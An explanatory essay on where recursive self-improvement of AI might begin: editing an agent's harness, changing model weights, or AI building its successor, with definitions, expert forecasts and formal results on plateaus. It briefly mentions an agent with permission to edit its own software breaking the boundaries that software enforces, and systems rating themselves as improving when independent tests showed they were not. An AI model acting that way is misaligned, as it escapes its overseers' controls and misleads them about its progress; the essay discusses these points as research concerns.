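# Recursive self-improvement of AI: does it begin with scaffolding or with changes to model weights?

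## What recursive self-improvement means and which parts of an AI system can change

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI system improves itself in a way that makes it better at making further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

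The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) could not establish who first used it, but in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* they credit its spread to work from 2001 and 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Good described a machine that builds another machine, while Yudkowsky emphasized one that rewrites itself. People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years with brains that have stayed much the same, but an AI might also be able to rewrite the machinery that produces its intelligence. Some of today's disagreement about where the process will begin goes back to this difference between Good and Yudkowsky.

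### The model and the harness

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent works through the project's files on its own. It is built around a language model, which takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. The surrounding software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of them.

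Training sets the model's weights. A training program feeds the model text, compares the model's probabilities with the fragment that came next, and computes an error. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and similar adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

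A model alone cannot fix a bug. It can produce text that amounts to "open this file", but the harness, which many researchers call scaffolding or a scaffold, has to open the file. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) counts prompts, tools, sandboxes, subagents and recovery paths among the harness's parts. To fix a bug, the harness sends the model the developer's request and some standing instructions, runs any command in the reply, and adds the result to the model's next input. It repeats this loop until the tests pass or the budget runs out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a model running in such a loop with tools and memory, so a model that is only called once is not an agent.

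Suppose the agent keeps failing on one project because the tests need a database running first. One fix is to change the harness by adding a line to the standing instructions, or a small script that starts the database whenever the model runs the tests. A person can read this change and can delete it in seconds. Another fix is to train the model on successful attempts at similar tasks until it starts the database without being instructed to. This training slightly changes a great many weights, and probably no single weight encodes "start the database". It may also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks.

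A system can therefore store the same lesson in either its harness or its weights. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), harness changes are usually faster to make, easier to reverse and more tied to their context, while weight changes take longer, need more computation and alter the model's behaviour broadly. A model is called frozen when its weights stay the same while the harness changes.

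### Changes that last and changes that compound

Much of what researchers call self-improvement does not change the system. The coding agent might write ten candidate fixes and keep the one that passes the tests, or criticise its own draft and revise it. These methods can improve results. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 configurations, in which the best gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used roughly twenty times the computation. But the agent doesn't keep the drafts after the task ends, and it starts on the next bug with the same weights and harness. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls this iteration, and reserves "self-improvement" for changes that the system uses in future tasks.

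Adding hardware fails the test for a similar reason. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that almost any program performs better with a faster processor or more memory. The upgrade does not make the program better at improving itself. To count, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not just buy more of the existing kind.

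Extra computation can still produce results that are then used to change the system itself. Saving a note in the harness on why nine of the ten fixes failed changes the harness for later tasks, and training on the tenth fix changes the weights. The self-improvement happens when the note is saved or the model is trained, and the long search only provides the results to save or train on.

A lasting change is not enough to count as recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy distinguishes between programs that modify themselves, programs that improve themselves, and programs that do so recursively. Some computer viruses modify themselves without improving when they rewrite their own code to escape detection. Recursive improvement requires that a program "gets better at getting better". A program that rewrites other programs to run faster can improve itself without meeting that requirement. If it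 is applied to its own code, it might speed up by 20 percent. Applying the faster version to itself might gain another 3 percent, and after a few more rounds the gains would stop (the figures are Yampolskiy's, for illustration). They stop because each new version runs faster but looks for the same savings, which earlier versions have already found.

The note about the database helps on one project but doesn't improve the agent's ability to find the next useful change. The improvement would be recursive if the agent rewrote the routine it uses to review its failures and propose changes to itself, and its later proposals were better as a result. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) follows Yampolskiy in putting the boundary at whether the improvement mechanism has itself improved, and finds no deployed system that has convincingly crossed it. In most systems, "the loop improves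 the system but nothing improves the loop" (*MetaRSI / RSI2*, 2026), because a fixed program proposes and applies the changes.

This boundary is harder to see in coding agents than in Yampolskiy's examples. A coding agent's harness is itself code, so an agent that gets better at programming in general might therefore get better at reprogramming itself, even if no one has changed a separate improvement routine. Experimenters have to measure whether it does, because a higher bug-fixing score doesn't show that the agent has become better at reprogramming itself.

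### Three routes

Ren and colleagues give a compact notation for what can change. An agent at step t is a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and Σ (sigma) for the harness, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A third item, Xₜ, is separate from both and holds the working state of the current task: the plan so far, the files the agent has just read, and its drafts. The agent normally discards Xₜ when the task is over. This is the formal version of the point about extra computation, which can improve Xₜ without changing θ or Σ.

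Self-improvement is then an update to the pair, based on what the agent's own activity produces, such as test results, critiques or proposed edits. Write E for those signals and U for the procedure that turns them into a committed change. In slightly shortened form, harness improvement is

Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁…Σₜ, E), with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

and improvement of the model is

θₜ₊₁ = U(θ₁…θₜ, E), with Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ

Neither line is recursive as written, because U could stay the same forever. The process becomes recursive when U can also change itself. In Ren and colleagues' account, an agent can store in its harness a procedure for editing itself, and later edit that procedure. For weight changes, U is typically a separate training program, which the model would need to be able to access and rewrite.

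In the harness route, self-improvement starts with an agent rewriting its own harness around a frozen model. The AI researcher Lilian Weng, in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), expects this route to matter first. The weights route starts with a model changing its own weights, either by editing them directly or by training on data it has generated. Some methods adjust the weights for a single query or session while the model is in use, and these changes count as lasting only if they persist after the session.

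In the successor route, AI does the research and engineering that trains the next model. This fits the notation badly because the next model may have a different design and start from fresh random weights, so θₜ₊₁ need not retain anything from θₜ. The word "self" also applies only loosely, since one system does the improving and a different system is the result. Chen and colleagues put this work in its own category, arguing that its gains compound "across systems, not within one".

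Their survey also gives a rough idea of where researchers have put their effort. Of the 1,250 papers, 393 concern improvement while a system is in use, 340 concern training on self-generated data or rewards, 318 concern the evaluators that determine what counts as better, and 139 concern automated research. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The first category includes revising single answers and adjusting weights during use as well as changing the harness, so its size does not show that the harness route is ahead. The figure for automated research understates the effort, because much of that work goes on inside AI companies and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders see only what the companies publish.

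### The dispute over the definition

People who ask where recursive self-improvement will begin often mean different things by the term. A short note by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, describes how their definitions differ. Everyone uses the term for feedback in which models' capabilities contribute to improving models. Some apply it to any such feedback, and the note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

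Some sources are hard to sort into these camps. The METR researchers count the online forum LessWrong among those who accept any feedback, but LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry defines the term more narrowly, as an improvement in one's own ability to make self-improvements. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records two ways Clark has used the term, a "maximalist" version in which an AI designs its successor autonomously and a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories see a compounding speedup in their own productivity.

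Writers also disagree about which part of an AI system must change for the term to apply. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects to using it for automated AI research. Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, with some understanding of how that algorithm works. Current models have no special insight into their own weights. When they do AI research, they adjust data and training settings from outside, much as human researchers do, and Lermen expects slower feedback from this than from direct self-editing. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, draws a similar line between an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers build other and better AI, and a "hard" kind, in which an AI modifies itself in ways that go beyond changing the values of its weights.

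The choice among these definitions can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. If any feedback counts, recursive self-improvement began years ago. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which deliberately uses an inclusive definition, lists AI that found better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By that definition, the process began with the mildest form of the successor route, in which people did nearly all the work. Favaro and Clark's definition also implies the successor route, but places the start in the future. It would exclude an agent that had rewritten its own harness many times, even if the changes had greatly improved it. The "hard" definition rules out the weights route as most researchers now practise it.

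The 2008 sense of recursive self-improvement is especially hard to apply to changes in the harness. A harness is source code that the agent can read and rewrite, which sounds like what Yudkowsky had in mind, but most of the agent's intelligence is in its weights, which this rewriting doesn't change. The question of whether a harness is part of "the algorithm it is running on" hardly arose before agents were made of a harness and a set of weights.

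Other definitions depend only on how large the effect of self-improvement is, regardless of which part of the system changes. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead model "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

The two conditions given earlier, that a change must last and that it must leave the system better at making the next one, do not favour any of the three routes in advance. Each route could meet them, and an experiment could show that one of them does not. Where a new model replaces the old one, the new model counts as the changed system. However, the conditions do not specify how large the improvements must be or how long they must continue. A loop that slightly improves its own ability to make improvements, does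 so twice, and then stalls would meet both conditions but matter little outside the laboratory.

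## The arguments over where it will begin

In July 2026 Weng predicted that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to start with a model directly rewriting its own weights. Weng expects that researchers and agents will first try to optimize the harness, and that mature harnesses will then allow AI to do research that improves the models. Weng limits the prediction to the near term and admits that it is hard to forecast how much the process will eventually depend on harnesses.

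Researchers have already made some progress on the first step. They first optimized the wording of instructions, then the information the model sees, how the agent divides up its work, the harness's code, and most recently the code that does the optimizing. In the earlier database example, a person would once have added the missing instruction, but an agent can now add it after reading its own failure logs. Weng expects harnesses to end up with fewer hand-written rules and more general mechanisms.

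The second step depends on the first because an AI that does research is also an agent with a harness. Research produces experiment logs, code changes and summaries of papers, often far more text than a model can take in at once. The harness has to keep all this in files, launch experiments, cancel the ones that fail and collect the results. Weng's path therefore leads into the successor route, and the claim is mainly about which comes first.

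Weng describes many experiments but gives little direct argument for why changes to the weights should come later. People who build agents give most of the reasons, which are practical.

### Reasons to begin with the harness

One reason to expect self-improvement to begin with the harness is cost. BDTechTalks' *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* says that training a model, or even fine-tuning one with public weights, is too expensive for most engineers, so the harness is the part they can most easily change. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, a newsletter article for teams that build AI applications, adds that a team owns its harness and can change, test and roll it back much more easily than a model. A self-improvement loop can make more attempts if each one is quick and cheap.

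Editing the scaffolding saves less computation than it seems to, though, because developers still have to test each change, usually by running the agent on many tasks with and without it. Gradient Flow points out that this loop uses computation to read old runs, write alternatives and test them, and that most of the proposals fail. If each test task takes an agent an hour, evaluating a one-line edit to the scaffolding can take as much computation as evaluating a new set of weights.

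People can also read harness changes and undo them. Chen and colleagues call harness self-modification the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent and outsiders can both inspect what it edits. Gradient Flow recommends starting with small edits, such as a memory update, because a wholesale redesign by the agent is much harder to understand or reverse. Recursive self-improvement would probably need some large changes, though. Weng worries that an agent with permission to edit the software that runs it could break the boundaries that software enforces, and wants permissions and security controls kept outside the loop.

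Another argument is that harnesses are mostly code, which current models write well. The post *Meta-Harness* describes an experiment in which a general-purpose coding agent looked through files from earlier runs, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote new harnesses. The new harnesses beat the strongest hand-made ones in text classification, mathematics and coding.

But models that program better may not write much better harness changes. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* cites a comparison in which models of different strength were within 3.1 points of one another at writing harness updates. How much an agent gained from an update varied far more, depending on the model that used it and the benchmark. If that result holds widely, it weakens the case for the harness route, which relies on the hope that an agent that programs better will also be better at improving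 itself.

Improving a harness also requires no training cluster and no access to the weights. Alex Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, argues that researchers have never had a better chance to build leading systems without expensive training. This explains why so many people can work on harnesses, but it is weaker evidence about where a consequential loop would start, because the largest AI companies have both the weights and the clusters. Even at those companies, however, the models' own access to the clusters could be limited. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, doubts that companies will set aside billions of dollars of computing for AI models to run experiments from end to end. A large training run needs people to approve the budget, while an agent can edit its own instructions at almost no cost.

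Finally, changing a model's weights can overwrite things it has learned, while editing its harness can't. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which favours the weights route, acknowledges that earlier methods of editing weights can miss related knowledge and harm general abilities. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when developers try not to make the model worse at other things.

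A frozen model can still behave worse after a bad harness edit, because a new instruction that helps with one task may interfere with another. Self-Harness, a system Weng describes, therefore accepts an edit only if performance doesn't fall on either the tasks that prompted the edit or a separate set. The weight edits in *BaseRSI* rewrite a few neurons in each layer and leave every other weight unchanged, and researchers can remove each edit separately. If that works in the largest models, weight changes could become nearly as easy to undo as harness changes.

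### Better models may absorb the gains

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, expects larger and better models to make most harnesses unnecessary. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown called harnesses "a crutch". Engineers had built elaborate systems that called models such as GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. OpenAI then trained models to reason before they answer, and these often did better when given only the question than when used inside the older systems. Brown advised developers not to spend six months building something that might be obsolete in six months.

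*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar forecast for almost all of today's harness code, and companies' experience lends it some support. According to *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, the agent company Manus rebuilt its harness five times in six months, and the software company Vercel removed 80 percent of its agent's tools and got faster answers in fewer steps. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, reports that Anthropic deleted 80 percent of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI has also trained a model to condense its own record of a long task when its context window fills up, which the harness used to do.

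People who make this argument often appeal to computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use more computation eventually beat hand-coded human knowledge. The *Meta-Harness* post argues that automated harness search is itself a general method that uses computation, so the lesson counts against hand-written harnesses and in favour of letting agents search for better ones. Alex Zhang goes further and argues that future language models will be what people now call scaffolds. On his view, a language model is any probabilistic function from text to text, which includes a program that calls a neural network repeatedly. This is partly a change of vocabulary, but it also rests on the factual claim that today's networks can do much more than simple use gets out of them. McAteer cites a test that supports this claim, in which the same model scored between 52.4 and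 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on the harness.

Weng grants that models may absorb many harness improvements, as they absorbed many prompt tricks, but holds that the interface with outside tools and context will remain. Someone will still have to supply goals, constraints, context and evaluation. McAteer would add permissions, because a model that sets its own is effectively unrestricted. These needs are a good reason to expect harnesses to survive, but a weaker one to expect self-improvement to happen in them. Stating a goal or limiting what an agent may do does not make the agent better at finding its next improvement. Evaluation is the exception, because a more reliable verifier helps with every later change.

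*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested whether a model can be trained to do on its own what it does with a harness. The researchers put a small model inside a harness that searched for solutions, recorded its runs, and trained a "student" model of the same size on the recordings. The tasks were completing strings of nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. The student never matched the model with its harness, even when the researchers varied the amount of data, the format of the recordings or the length of training. Larger students caught up and eventually did better. A student of the original size could match a much simpler harness on familiar problems. In arithmetic, a model trained to write out more steps could also match one with a harness.

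The pattern held for a pretrained model on competition mathematics. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights solved 43.6 percent of the problems with a harness that made 85 calls. The student, answering in one pass, levelled off near 36 percent. A student with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

Gai and colleagues also prove a limit on what a model can do without a harness. The task is to determine whether any route leads from one point to another in a network of points joined by one-way links. With a harness, the model only has to determine whether a link joins two given points. The harness keeps a list of the points reached so far, queries the model about links from each of them, and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of points. Without the harness, the model has to solve the whole problem itself. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has a fixed number of layers,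 so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes something down. Such models can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve, even if they write out a short chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most complexity theorists believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰, and if they are right, no model of this kind can solve the route-finding problem for every network.

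These results support Brown's prediction about future models, which can be larger or reason for longer. They count against the idea that a model of a given size can always absorb its own harness. *BaseRSI* reports that an edited model outperformed the same model with its harness. This is consistent with the other results because the harness there added only a procedure to the prompt or a finer view of an image. Such a harness is much closer to the simple one that the same-size student could learn than to a long search.

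A gain made in the harness survives when a later model absorbs it. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) treats harnesses as sources of training data, because the record of an agent's work can help train a later model. Suppose an agent improves its harness, the better harness produces better training data, and the next model no longer needs the harness. Engineers would delete the harness, but self-improvement would still have begun there. Brown's argument is strong against the view that gains will pile up in a harness for years, but much weaker against Weng's claim about where self-improvement begins.

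### Drawing out ability or adding it

Another objection is that a harness only draws out what a model can already do. Gradient Flow says that better prompts and workflows cannot give a model abilities it lacks. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that changes both harness and weights, reports that most harness edits in earlier work fixed software problems, such as how the agent reads its output or when it retries a failed step. The edits rarely produced expert reasoning that no prompt could have elicited from the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers it plausible that frozen weights ultimately limit what a system can do, which is a matter for formal analysis.

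The route-finding example shows that "what a model can already do" is ambiguous. A model that can check a single link may not be able to find a route on its own, but it can when run in a loop. The agent as a whole has gained an ability, but the harness supplied the search procedure and memory, and the reliability of each step still came from the weights.

Reliability matters a great deal in long tasks. McAteer gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If a task takes 20 steps and every one must succeed, the agent finishes about 36 percent of its tasks (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 82 percent. A harness that can detect errors can get part of this gain by retrying, but some of it has to come from a model that makes fewer errors.

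Weng cites a case in which the model mattered even more. A program called STOP used a language model to improve its own improvement routine. Results got better over successive rounds with GPT-4 but worse with weaker models. Weng concludes that a recursive structure isn't enough unless the base model is capable enough to improve the mechanism. Self-improvement could still begin with the harness, but perhaps only after training has produced a strong enough model.

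### The case for changing the weights

Zhang and colleagues object that every addition to a harness takes up space in every request, and that the gain disappears when someone removes the harness. If a harness adds 1,000 tokens of instructions to each request, the model has to process a billion extra tokens over a million requests. A model with the same lesson in its weights doesn't need those tokens, although someone must first pay to change the weights. For a frequent task, changing the weights could easily be cheaper.

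An instruction such as "Start the database before the tests" fits in one line of a prompt, but weights may also hold skills that nobody knows how to write down. Weng reports that AI systems doing research lack craft knowledge, such as how to judge whether an experimental result is plausible, predict how hard an idea will be to implement, or tell which comparisons matter. People mostly learn these things through practice, and it is hard to imagine instructions that would replace it. If better research judgement allows improvement to compound, training has an advantage over editing prompts.

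A model can change its weights many times without improving the way it changes them. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model on successful behaviour from several harnesses and repeats the process as the model improves. The training method, the verifier and the collection of harnesses all stay fixed, and the paper distinguishes this repeated training from redesigning the improvement algorithm. In *BaseRSI*, the model proposes its own harness changes and supplies the signals for editing its own weights, but the researchers designed the editing procedure.

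Both systems also learn from harnesses. *BaseRSI* looks for a useful addition to the harness, tests it, and then writes its effect into the weights. Although the aim is to improve the weights, the first change happens in the harness. This fits Weng's prediction fairly well, though two systems are not much evidence about what a more capable AI would do.

### The case for building a successor

The leading companies are mainly pursuing the successor route. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes an industry that has moved from searching broadly for general intelligence to targeting coding and AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60 percent chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expresses a "strong expectation" in *An Alien Mind*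 that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI usually advances when researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, rarely through sudden insight, and that Claude is already good at this work. In a video that Willison (2026) transcribed, the company gave investors a more specific account of how gains could compound. A "compute multiplier" is a discovery that makes training more efficient, so a fourfold multiplier lets a developer train the same model with 25 units of computation instead of 100. Multipliers combine, so a fourfold and a twofold multiplier together make an eightfold one. Anthropic expects Claude eventually to find them by itself, faster and faster. Companies have an obvious interest in telling investors this, but the mechanism is clear enough to test.

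Building a successor also has the widest scope. A successor can have a different design, more weights and new training data, so it can improve beyond what is possible with a frozen model or small edits to existing weights. However, each round takes longer and costs more.

People still do important parts of the work. Anthropic says Claude remains much worse at choosing goals than at carrying them out. OpenAI says in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Lambert expects this to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single score, but building a leading model means balancing many aims at once. Thousands of copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas, and a few researchers still have to direct them.

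Lambert illustrates the last problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

With *h* at 10 percent, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the process only tenfold, and at 5 percent the limit is twentyfold. Anthropic replies that progress could still compound if people did only the few percent of the work that involves setting directions, because each person would then direct far more work. The arithmetic allows both positions, and the disagreement is about how small the human share can get. A fixed share permits a large one-off speedup, while a share that shrinks with each new model would allow the speedup to keep growing. Slow experiments and compute shortages impose a similar limit. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the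 company Mechanize, points to data and compute bottlenecks.

Some researchers don't clearly belong to one side. Jeff Clune, who helped develop automated harness design, co-founded a company to build AI that poses and solves its own research questions. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Clune said self-improving AI had about a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, was more doubtful in the same article, arguing that models could not yet judge their own results well enough, so an autonomous loop might stop after its first round.

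### What counts as the "self"

Yang's doubt applies to every route, and in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) turns it into a question about what the "self" that improves is. A loop needs some signal to distinguish better from worse, and something has to produce that signal and revise it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio quotes Chen and colleagues, who observe that every improvement loop rests on a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

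In the harness experiments, an agent may rewrite its code, but people choose the benchmark used to select which version to keep. In the weights experiments, people usually write the training program and the grader. At an AI company, staff choose the goals and control the computing budget. Self-improvement is nothing new if the "self" includes these people, but if it includes only the AI, much of what looks like self-improvement is people improving an AI with its help.

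Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would keep improving. Agents that run on the same trained model tend to converge on similar ideas, and Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. A 2026 study gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they responded poorly to feedback and did not recognize when an approach had failed and they should start again.

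This is strong evidence that those agents could not run a research programme alone, which the successor route would eventually require. It is less relevant to an agent that improves its harness against a fixed test, because people have already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Models may also need clear right answers less than Salvaggio suggests. Brown points to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes long reports. No simple check can establish that a report is good, yet Brown considers the models very capable at writing them.

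Still, an agent that writes good reports may be a poor judge of its own progress. Gradient Flow describes an experiment in which systems rated themselves as improving, but independent tests showed that many were not. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker can verify the result and weakest where a model relies on its own judgment. In nearly all the papers they surveyed, people still audit the outcome.

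In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers train AI specifically to do research with human researchers, from choosing ideas to running experiments. They think that full self-improvement is dangerous and may take time to achieve. Their proposal would make human involvement in the loop a goal of AI development, whereas Clark and Pachocki expect AI to take over more and more of the human part.

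## Formal results on how far a frozen model can go

### Proof before change

The best-known formal design for a self-improving program treats harness and weights alike. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with two programs, one that solves problems and interacts with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the software, along with attempted proofs that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may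 replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine keeps its current software, it can continue searching and may find a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes must therefore be worth more than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function, so the machine cannot take a small gain that prevents a larger one.

The condition does not depend on which part of the machine changes. Schmidhuber's examples include how the machine divides its time between the two programs, its axioms, its hardware, and its utility function, provided the new utility function is better by the standard of the old one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* lists one exemption, the hardware interface reserved for the clock and incoming data. A language model's weights and its harness would both be strings of bits in the machine's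 memory.

Most harness edits would probably be about as hard to justify as changes to the weights, although Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, it may be possible to prove that the script starts the database before the tests. But to prove that the agent will then fix more bugs, the machine would have to reason about how the model responds, which depends on its billions of weights. Edits that help regardless of how the model behaves, such as one that makes the tests run faster, are easier to justify.

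A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time. For an agent built on a language model, that would rule out nearly every useful change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) therefore drops the proof requirement as impractical and instead tests each new version of an agent, keeping only those that still compile and can still edit code.

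Testing can't guarantee that a change helps, because a test covers only a sample of tasks and a useless change can pass by luck. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, it will accept about five of them. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that separates the search for changes from the test that confirms them, and limits the risk of wrong acceptances over the whole series of changes. With a stricter limit, the system accepts fewer bad changes but also rejects more good ones.

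### A ceiling for a frozen model

A system that tests its changes needs a score, and most scores have a maximum. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and two colleagues work out how this maximum affects an agent that repeatedly revises its output.

Let V be the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, let V₀ be its starting value, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t. Since V cannot pass 1, all the gains together cannot exceed the room left at the start:

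η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.40 can gain at most 0.60, however many rounds it runs. If every gain is positive and the total is finite, the gains must shrink toward zero. The theorem does not determine how fast they shrink.

Gains also get harder to make near the top because each change puts more existing successes at risk. *TransHarness* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If an agent solves a share p of its tasks, and a harness change rescues a share r of the failures but breaks a share q of the successes, the net gain is

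(1 − p)r − pq

Suppose a change rescues 30 percent of failures and breaks 5 percent of successes. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks gains 12.5 percentage points, one that solves 80 percent gains 2 points, and one that solves 90 percent loses 1.5 points. The same arithmetic applies to changes to the weights, so a slowdown on a fixed test is not specific to changing the harness.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also prove that if every round adds at least some fixed positive amount c, the score after T rounds is at least V₀ + Tc, which eventually passes any limit. An agent that starts at 0.40 and gains 0.01 a round would be above 1 after 61 rounds. The scale used in the first theorem doesn't allow scores above 1, so gains of at least c can continue indefinitely only if the score has no maximum.

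The paper draws a criterion from the two results: self-revision levels off while the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and it can avoid this plateau only if that set keeps growing. Growth alone isn't enough, because gains can shrink even as the set grows. The criterion also goes somewhat beyond the proofs, which concern the maximum score. On a pass rate, gains must shrink even if the set of reachable changes grows forever. On an open-ended measure, such as transactions per second, the first theorem does not apply, and the paper has only informal reasons to expect a plateau, such as overfitting to a fixed set of tests. The ability to improve oneself has no obvious maximum, but almost every benchmark has one, so benchmark scores may level off only because they are close to that maximum.

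The result about frozen models needs two assumptions. Write W for the frozen weights and C for the harness that the agent may change.

- M1: rewriting C can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach while W stays the same.
- M2: there is a best quality, V*(W), that the agent cannot exceed with any harness the model can construct.

If both hold, the agent can improve for a while by rewriting its harness, but it levels off at or below V*(W). Getting past that ceiling requires changing the model's weights or architecture.

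Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's quality starts at 0.40, its ceiling is 0.80, and each round of harness changes closes 30 percent of the remaining gap. The first round adds 0.12, which is 30 percent of the 0.40 gap, and brings the agent to 0.52. The next three rounds bring it to 0.604, 0.663 and 0.704. A fifth round would add less than 0.03. If new weights raise the ceiling to 0.95 before that round, the gap grows from 0.096 to 0.246, and the fifth round adds about 0.074 instead. The sixth round brings the agent to 0.829, above its old ceiling.

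A jump like this can also happen without new weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an agent held up by a test that passes and fails at random. The agent writes a script that isolates the test, and in later rounds it can check fixes it couldn't check before. If the old harness had limited the agent to 0.60 and the script raised that limit to 0.80, the agent's gains would speed up much as they would after retraining. So if M2 holds, an agent with a frozen model will eventually plateau, but it may not approach the plateau smoothly.

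Neither M1 nor M2 is proved, and nobody has measured either. The researchers checked the algebra with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, but this check cannot show that the assumptions fit real agents. M2 also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because there is always some best achievable value on a scale from 0 to 1. The important question is how far below 1 that value lies for a particular model, and the result provides no way to calculate it.

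For some tasks the ceiling could be 1. A harness is a program, so it could try every possible program, from shortest to longest, and keep any that passes the tests. Schmidhuber discusses a method of this kind, Leonid Levin's universal search. It eventually solves any solvable problem whose answers are quick to check, but Schmidhuber says the slowdown is typically far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Given enough time, even a very weak frozen model could use such a harness, so V*(W) is informative only for a given budget of time and computation.

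*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) supports this with a different argument. Lu considers all the yes-or-no tasks that a program could solve with a fixed set of resources, given unlimited time and memory. An agent can rewrite its solver, its evaluator and even its improver without leaving this class. New weights do not enlarge the class either, because a trained model is a finite file that a program could have contained from the start. Only a new outside source of answers could enlarge it. In principle, then, changing the harness and changing the weights have the same limit, and any difference in how far they can go comes from the time and memory they need. Lu's results put no limit on practical improvement.

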